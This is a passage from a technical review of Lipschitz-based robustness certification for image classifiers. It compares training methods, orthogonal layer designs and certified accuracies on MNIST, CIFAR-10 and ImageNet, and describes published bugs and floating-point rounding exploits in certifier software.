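| 256 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 512 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Extra depth helped less in higher dimensions. Training may not have found the best weights, but networks with activations that sort values instead of clipping them scored between 0.72 and 1.00 on the same task.

How the norm is limited also matters. In another test, Anil and colleagues trained three-layer networks to separate real images from generated ones, again with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. ReLU networks with spectral normalisation, which limits only the largest singular value, reached an average output difference of 0.95 on MNIST and 1.12 on CIFAR-10. Setting all singular values to 1 raised these to 1.40 and 1.39. When only the largest singular value is limited, the others usually end up below the limit, and the signal shrinks in those directions.

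The unused slope was much smaller on an actual classification task. Anil and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 10, keeping all singular values of the weight matrices equal, apart from a fixed scale. The steepest slope at the training images was closer to 8 than to 10, so the product was at most about 1.25 times the true constant. In ordinary MNIST networks, the product was up to 42,000 times the steepest slope found.

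This network mainly lost non-linearity. In an unconstrained network, almost no unit was active on more than 40% of the training images. Tighter limits made units active more often, and in the worst case about 10% of them were active on every image and so acted linearly. Anil and colleagues are unsure how much this reduces what the network can represent.

Three of the four constraints did not reduce ordinary accuracy on MNIST. In ReLU networks with three layers and 1,024 units per hidden layer, the test error was 1.61% without constraints, 1.54% with all singular values equal, 1.54% with spectral normalisation and 1.43% with Parseval updates. The l-infinity constraint raised it to 2.25%. But the researchers tried several constants, up to 100 for the strictly constrained networks, and test error does not measure margins.

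Huster and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST and added the product of the norms of its two weight matrices to the loss. A moderate penalty extended the range of certified radii. Increasing the penalty further reduced accuracy on unaltered images and eventually stopped improving the certificates. With the l2 penalty, deeper networks did only slightly better, and with the l-infinity penalty they were hard to train.

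The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on the test images, and neither more units nor longer training improved them much. Huster and colleagues conclude that the networks were underfitting. The distances between MNIST images would in principle allow a classifier with a certified l2 radius of 2.03 on 95% of the images they measured, far larger than the penalised networks achieved.

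Huster and colleagues' comparison with a tighter bound supports this explanation. The tighter bound, from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), applies to networks with one hidden layer. It considers both weight matrices together and searches for the worst gates, which gives the exact value of 1 for |x|. Huster and colleagues approximately reproduced the training method based on this bound and obtained better certificates on MNIST than with the product. Along one line through the input space, the resulting function had more variability than any network with the same product could have, so the tighter bound allowed the network to learn a function that the product would have excluded. Because this result covers only one line in one network, it shows that the restriction can matter in practice but not how much of the improvement it explains.

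### How much depth and width can compensate

Approximation theory studies how large a network must be to approximate every function in some class to within a given error. Deep ReLU networks are very efficient at this when the product is not limited. For example, the usual construction approximates x² between 0 and 1 by composing tent-shaped functions. Ten tents reduce the error to 2^−22, but each tent multiplies the product by 6√2. The product therefore reaches about 1.9 billion, while the true Lipschitz constant of x² on this range is 2.

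*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results for networks with limited norms. For products of l-infinity norms, the error guarantee from Jiao, Wang and Yang (2023) improves with network size only if the budget grows too. This fits the limit for |x|, where extra layers cannot reduce the error below 0.25.

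For networks with one hidden layer, Yang and Zhou showed that more width can compensate for a small norm budget if the target function is smooth enough. Rougher functions need both more width and a larger budget. For functions of two inputs with a limited slope but no further smoothness, halving the guaranteed error takes four times the width and 2.8 times the norm budget.

Shi and colleagues obtain a guarantee that improves with depth, but for a refined product, called the split product. Two units with exactly opposite weights and biases, such as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), can never be active together, so the split product uses each layer's norm only over sets of units that contain no such pair. It is still a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It equals 1 for |x| and for a stack of m tents that together compute a single tent, while the ordinary product for that stack is 2^m.

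With this bound, Shi and colleagues approximate x² to within 2^−D using D hidden layers of at most three units. The split product never exceeds 2.33, close to the true Lipschitz constant of 2. The construction rescales the tents so that none has a slope steeper than 1 and pairs every amplification with a matching reduction.

Their main theorem extends this to functions of d inputs with smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. For s > d/2 + 1, the error falls like D^(−s/d), apart from logarithmic factors, as the depth grows like D · log D while the width and the split product stay fixed. Depth can therefore fully compensate for a limit on the product, provided that the function is smooth enough and the bound accounts for opposite units.

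These conditions exclude image classifiers. With one input, the theorem requires a smoothness above 1.5, which excludes |x|, whose smoothness is 1. With the 784 inputs of MNIST, it requires a smoothness above 393. One part of the construction allows a width of 20d · 4^d + 8d + 2 for d inputs, which is 658 units for two inputs and about 10^476 for MNIST.

In low dimensions, penalizing the split product need not reduce accuracy when the true function is smooth and the data are noisy. Shi and colleagues fitted networks with eight units per layer to 500 noisy samples of known functions with one or two inputs. They repeated each of 24 settings 100 times, with and without the penalty. In every setting, the penalty reduced the steepest slope measured on a grid of test points by 31% to 75%, though these measurements are not certificates. The average error on new inputs rose slightly in most settings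 with one input and fell in all twelve with two inputs.

A ReLU network can have many bends and still have a small Lipschitz constant. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a class of residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate every real-valued function whose constant is also at most 1 on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The bound on these networks comes from the design of whole residual blocks, not from limiting the norm of each matrix separately.

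## Can networks be trained so that the product certifies useful radii?

Networks can be trained so that the product certifies useful radii for l2 perturbations. The layer-wise product alone now certifies about four in five CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255 for the best networks, and none for ordinary networks. Training has to reward large margins as well as limit the layer norms, because otherwise the margins can shrink along with the product. The layers also have to pass on as much of the allowed slope as possible.

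### A loss that contains the certificate

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed together with the margin certificate, builds the certificate into the training loss. Let K be the product bound and ε the radius to be certified. For each training image, the method adds √2 · ε · K to the logit of every wrong class. The correct class still has the highest logit exactly when the product certifies the image at radius ε. The method then computes the usual cross-entropy loss from the adjusted logits, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the correct class.

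In the photograph example, the logits are 8 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". If we ignore the other classes, softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.7%, so ordinary training has almost no loss left to reduce on this image. With K = 10 and ε = 0.3, Lipschitz-margin training raises the logit for "dog" from 3 to 7.24. "Cat" still has the higher logit, but the probability of "dog" rises to 32% and the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.38. Training can reduce this loss by widening the margin or lowering K, and either change enlarges the certified radius.

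GloRo networks, from Leino and colleagues, keep the original logits and add one more, for an extra class that means "not certified". Let j be the predicted class, y_i the logit of class i, and K_ij a bound on the margin Lipschitz constant for classes i and j. The extra logit is

max over i ≠ j of (y_i + ε · K_ij).

If the extra logit is the highest, the network gives no certificate. In the example, K_ij = 10 gives an extra logit of 6, which is below 8, but K_ij = 20 gives 9. "Not certified" is never the correct label, so ordinary cross-entropy training pushes the extra logit down.

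Lipschitz-margin training raises every wrong logit, even for classes whose boundaries lie far from the image, while GloRo penalises only the class that most threatens the prediction. Leino and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which Lipschitz-margin training certified fewer images than methods based on local bounds or linear programming. GloRo certifies more than either. Its best results come from a loss with two terms, one for correct predictions and one for how much the extra class changes the predicted probabilities. The relative weight of the two terms sets how much accuracy to trade for certification.

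The table compares GloRo with ordinary training. "Under attack" is the accuracy against projected gradient descent.

| Data set | l2 radius | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: certified | GloRo: clean | GloRo: under attack | GloRo: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.7% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
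| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

Fazlyab and colleagues reached 63.4% at the larger MNIST radius by training with the tighter LipLT bound. The tighter bound therefore improved very little on a product that training had already made small.

The method is also fast. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 6.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 for ordinary training and 47.5 for a rival method that trains with local bounds. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which averages the predictions for many noisy copies of an image, certified 64.2% on CIFAR-10 but took more than ten hours, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

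### The product tightens when training penalises it

GloRo training lowers both the true Lipschitz constant and the looseness of the product bound. Leino and colleagues searched their trained networks for steep points, which gives a lower bound on the global constant. They also searched near each test image.

| Data set | Product | Steepest slope found | Product / slope | Average slope found near test images |
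|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the product was more than 10 million. If the products bound the Lipschitz constants of differences between logits, then certifying a radius of 36/255 requires the top logit to exceed every other by 2.2 in the GloRo-trained network and by more than a million in the ordinary one.

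Typical distances between images of different classes allow a looseness of up to 1.28 for MNIST at radius 1.58 and 16 for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, and GloRo's products stay within these limits. On CIFAR-10, replacing the product with the steepest slope found would raise the share of certified images only from 58% to 64%. This replacement would not give valid certificates, but the small gain suggests that most of the remaining failures come from wrong predictions and small margins, and few from looseness.

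Kuang and colleagues found the same tightening with an even simpler loss, which adds the product, multiplied by a fixed coefficient, to the ordinary loss. In their preferred network, each hidden unit turns its input h into two outputs, cos h and sin h. The squares of their slopes, −sin h and cos h, add up to 1, so the pair preserves the size of any small change in h and no unit can be dead. A bias only rotates the pair, and the next weight matrix can absorb the rotation, so biases can no longer cause a cancellation that the product doesn't reflect. For one hidden layer with an invertible square weight matrix, they prove that the product exceeds the true constant by a factor of less than √2 times the matrix's condition number.

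On MNIST, the penalty had the following effect:

| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 187 | 5.69 |
| Steepest slope found | 59 | 5.18 |
| Product / slope | 3.2 | 1.10 |
| Test error | 1.70% | 1.41% |
| Test error under an l2 attack of size 0.5 | 13.0% | 4.9% |

The penalty reduced the true constant at least tenfold, because the regularised network's upper bound is a tenth of the slope found in the network trained without it. The March 2026 version states that the regularised network is 98% accurate and has a constant between 5.5 and 6, but its results table gives a range of 5.18 to 5.69. The singular values of the penalised weight matrices cluster near the largest one. This fits the theorem that, without activation functions, the product is exact only if every matrix stretches all directions equally.

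Kuang and colleagues describe this as an order-of-magnitude improvement over earlier networks, whose bounds ranged from 50 to 500. That comparison doesn't account for margins, and GloRo's MNIST network had already reached a bound of 2.3. With a product of 5.69, certifying an l2 radius of 0.3 requires a margin of 2.4, which is realistic, but a radius of 1.58 requires a margin of 12.7.

### Layers that preserve length

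A network can also have a small product by construction. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x, so its norm is 1 and it never shortens a vector. ReLU can shorten vectors because it sets negative values to zero, so most 1-Lipschitz networks use an activation function that sorts instead. MaxMin (or MinMax) takes the units in pairs and outputs the larger value of each pair followed by the smaller. GroupSort, from Anil and colleagues, sorts larger groups. Sorting only reorders values, so its Jacobian at almost every input is a permutation matrix, which preserves length.

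To compute |x| with one hidden layer, a ReLU network needs a product of 2, while a MaxMin network can achieve a product of 1, which equals the true Lipschitz constant. In the MaxMin network, the input weights (1, −1)/√2 turn x into x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2 combine them into |x|. Both weight matrices have norm 1.

Orthogonal layers also cannot be misaligned, because they stretch all directions equally.

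Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build an orthogonal matrix from a matrix V that training can change freely. V has m rows and n independent columns, with n smaller than m. The weight matrix is

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

1. P is symmetric, because transposing the product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ gives the same product again.
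2. P² = P, because the factor VᵀV in the middle of P · P cancels one of the two inverses.
3. W is therefore symmetric too, and WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.
4. Hence ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖² for every x, whatever the entries of V.

P projects a vector onto the span of V's columns, and W reverses the part of the vector inside that span. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), each of length 1. V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V would make P the identity and W = −I, leaving nothing to learn.

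For a convolution, Lai and colleagues apply the formula separately to the small matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform. Making the reshaped kernel orthogonal would not make the layer orthogonal, for the same reason that the kernel's norm is not the layer's norm. A single layer of this kind can only represent reflections, but deep networks made of them performed about as well as those with more general orthogonal layers.

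A layer does not have to be exactly orthogonal to be 1-Lipschitz. Several designs only guarantee that no vector gets longer:

- **Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL)** divide each column of a free matrix A by √d_i, where d_i is the sum of the absolute values in row i of AᵀA. This works because the diagonal matrix of the d_i minus AᵀA never has a negative eigenvalue. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), d is 18 and 2, and the result is exactly orthogonal.
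- **Convex potential layers (CPL)** compute x − 2Aᵀ · ReLU(Ax) / ‖A‖².
- **SDP-based layers (SLL)** have the same form as CPL but replace ‖A‖² with row sums like those in AOL, so they need no power iteration.
- **Sandwich layers** use a formula whose output always satisfies the LipSDP condition, so training never has to solve a semidefinite programme.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) prints the AOL formula without the square root. For the one-entry matrix A = 1/2, that version would give a layer that doubles its input.

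Bounding a CPL block as a whole gives a tighter result than bounding its parts separately. The shortcut x has constant 1 and the branch has a constant of at most 2, so adding them gives a bound of 3. But the block's Jacobian is I − 2AᵀDA / ‖A‖², where D is the diagonal matrix of ReLU gates. The eigenvalues of AᵀDA lie between 0 and ‖A‖², so the Jacobian's lie between −1 and 1. Since the Jacobian is also symmetric, the block's constant is at most 1. Hu and colleagues report that, in experiments, AOL, CPL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal after training, even if they did not start that way.

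In the latest version of their work, Kuang and colleagues compare their cosine-sine networks with Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL networks at equal Lipschitz bounds. CPL reached the lowest training loss at bounds of 10, 12.9 and 16.7, so penalizing the product was not the best choice at those bounds. The comparison does not cover certified accuracy, which also depends on the margins for new images.

### A network without convolutions

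Orthogonal convolutions take a lot of computation because the Fourier method needs complex arithmetic at every frequency, so Hu and colleagues avoid them in LipNeXt. They prove that a wraparound convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, leaves the others in place, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels at each position.

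Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels, which is MaxMin in other coordinates. Changing coordinates from (a, b) to (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, taking the absolute value of the second number, and changing back gives the larger of a and b, followed by the smaller.

Training keeps each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix, the exponential of a small update. The updates are so small that a few terms of the exponential series are usually enough. The method resets all singular values to 1 once per pass through the data to remove the accumulated error. This requires at most about five extra matrix multiplications per update, and Hu and colleagues used it to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

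### How much the best networks certify

The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The ordinary network is Leino and colleagues' baseline, and BRONet is the network Lai and colleagues built from their reflections. The networks in the last two rows were also trained on extra images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
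| Ordinary | not given | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GloRo | not given | 77.0% | 58.4% | not given | not given |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
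| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Training can make certified radii larger while lowering clean accuracy. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table but, among networks trained without extra images, the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. Extra images help more than changing the layer type. They raise the certified accuracy of networks with BRO layers at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%, while seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz or penalised network that all used such images lie between 76.4% and 78.3%. One of the seven reaches 78.1% without 1-Lipschitz layers, using a penalty on a product estimated by power iteration, as in GloRo. With enough data, penalising the product therefore works almost as well as using layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction.

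On ImageNet the remaining loss is larger. LiResNet, in the first row, is an earlier residual network whose training also penalises the product. The LiResNet and LipNeXt results use a separately trained network for each radius.

| Network | Extra images | Clean (trained for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (trained for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
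| BRONet, 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | not given | not given |
| BRONet, 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | not given | not given |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 percentage points over earlier networks trained without extra images. BRONet trained with extra images is only half a point behind LipNeXt and has less than a twentieth of its parameters. At radius 1, the gain is 8 points over LiResNet, the only earlier network of this kind in the comparison.

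A radius of 1 is more than 100,000 times the radius the product certified for AlexNet at a margin of 10. But ordinary classifiers passed 80% clean accuracy on ImageNet years ago, so LipNeXt loses more than 20 points to certify a radius of 36/255 and about 40 to certify a radius of 1. A radius of 36/255 is also a weaker standard on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because the same l2 change is spread over far more values (150,528 in a 224-by-224 colour image).

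Larger networks may narrow the gap. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, with accuracy rising only from 26.2% to 26.8% when a network of width 2,048 went from 32 to 128 layers.

### Why l-infinity needs a different kind of unit

None of this carries over well to the l-infinity norm. Leino and colleagues found the product loose in that norm and left l-infinity certification to other methods. The reason is that many orthogonal matrices combine their inputs while preserving every l2 length, but a square matrix that preserves every l-infinity length can only reorder its inputs and flip their signs, because each row and column has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1.

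Any layer that does combine inputs must have a smaller slope in some directions. For example, the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) has l-infinity norm 1, because the absolute values in each row sum to 1. It turns the change (1, 1) into (1, 0), which is just as large, but a second layer with the same matrix turns (1, 0) into (½, ½). Two layers together halve every input, so ten have a true Lipschitz constant of 1/32, while the product of their norms is still 1. Multiplying the matrix by √2 makes it orthogonal, so in the l2 norm the product is exact for any number of layers.

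In 2021, Bohang Zhang and co-authors replaced the weighted sum altogether. A unit in their l-infinity distance network stores a list of numbers w and outputs

‖x − w‖ + b,

where the norm is the largest difference between an input value and the corresponding entry of w. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some l-infinity distance cannot change ‖x − w‖ by more than that distance. Every unit therefore has a constant of at most 1, and so does every layer, because the largest change among its outputs is the change in one unit. No restriction on w is necessary. A single unit with w = 0 and b = 0 computes |x|, for which a ReLU network needs a product of 2 in this norm. With the factor 2 for l-infinity certificates, a margin of 16/255, or 0.063, certifies the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

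The drawback is that each unit responds only to the input value furthest from its stored number, so training gets a gradient for one weight at a time. The original method starts with an lp norm for a moderate p, which involves all the inputs, and raises p during training. Early in training, however, the Lipschitz constant is above 1. For p = 8 and 3,072 inputs, one layer can enlarge an l-infinity change by a factor of 3,072^(1/8), or about 2.7, and these factors multiply across layers.

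A 2022 follow-up paper changed the loss to address this and raised the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%. A second 2022 paper by Zhang's group proves that networks of norm-limited linear layers and activation functions that act on one value at a time cannot represent some simple functions whose l-infinity Lipschitz constant is 1, even functions of only two inputs. Taking a maximum or sorting avoids this limitation, which is why distance units and GroupSort can do better.

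### Whether the computed certificate is true

Any of these certificates can be invalid if the software computes it inaccurately. Power iteration approaches each norm from below, so it can give too small a product. Leino and colleagues accept this during training and run the iteration to convergence afterwards, but a value that has stopped changing isn't necessarily an upper bound.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix G with GᵀG, which squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so after k rounds the 2^k-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose spectral norm is 4.2426, the bound starts at 4.472 and falls to 4.256 after one round and 4.2427 after two.

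Layers that are orthogonal by construction have a similar problem when the construction is approximate. One design computes a matrix exponential from a truncated series, and Lai and colleagues cite evidence that the truncation can give layers with Lipschitz constants above 1. Another uses Newton's method to find a matrix square root, and they observed that this method loses orthogonality on badly conditioned matrices, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Their own formula uses no iteration.

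Programming errors can matter even more. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes two bugs in the published GloRo code. To exploit the first, the researchers trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This leaves the function essentially unchanged, but the code then computed far too small a Lipschitz constant. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. The second bug made the code certify any output whose logits are all equal, at every radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output.

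Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier uses Gram iteration, the sharper margin certificate, and exact fractions to avoid rounding. The proof covers dense ReLU networks and assumes that they also compute without rounding.

Real networks round their calculations, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the looseness of the product does not leave enough room to absorb the resulting error. For each of three networks that the verified certifier had handled, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, a search found pairs of inputs that break a certificate in 32-bit arithmetic, at tiny radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search among eight-bit images found no false certificate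 for any test image.

An attacker who controls the weights can use rounding error to break certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit of the last hidden layer in the MNIST network and cancelled it with the biases of the output layer. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, and biases do not enter the product. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the network loses most of the detail in its hidden values before the subtraction. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an eight-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same manipulation broke at least 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of those issued there.

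A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead computes a separate bound on the rounding error over the whole ball around an image and requires the margin to exceed L · ε plus this bound. The new check rejects every certificate that the searches had broken and takes milliseconds per image. It lowers certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding in higher precision before deployment recovers most of the loss. So far the method applies to dense networks. LipNeXt still certifies with the formula for exact arithmetic, and it trains in a 16-bit format whose relative rounding error is about 65,000 times that of 32-bit numbers.
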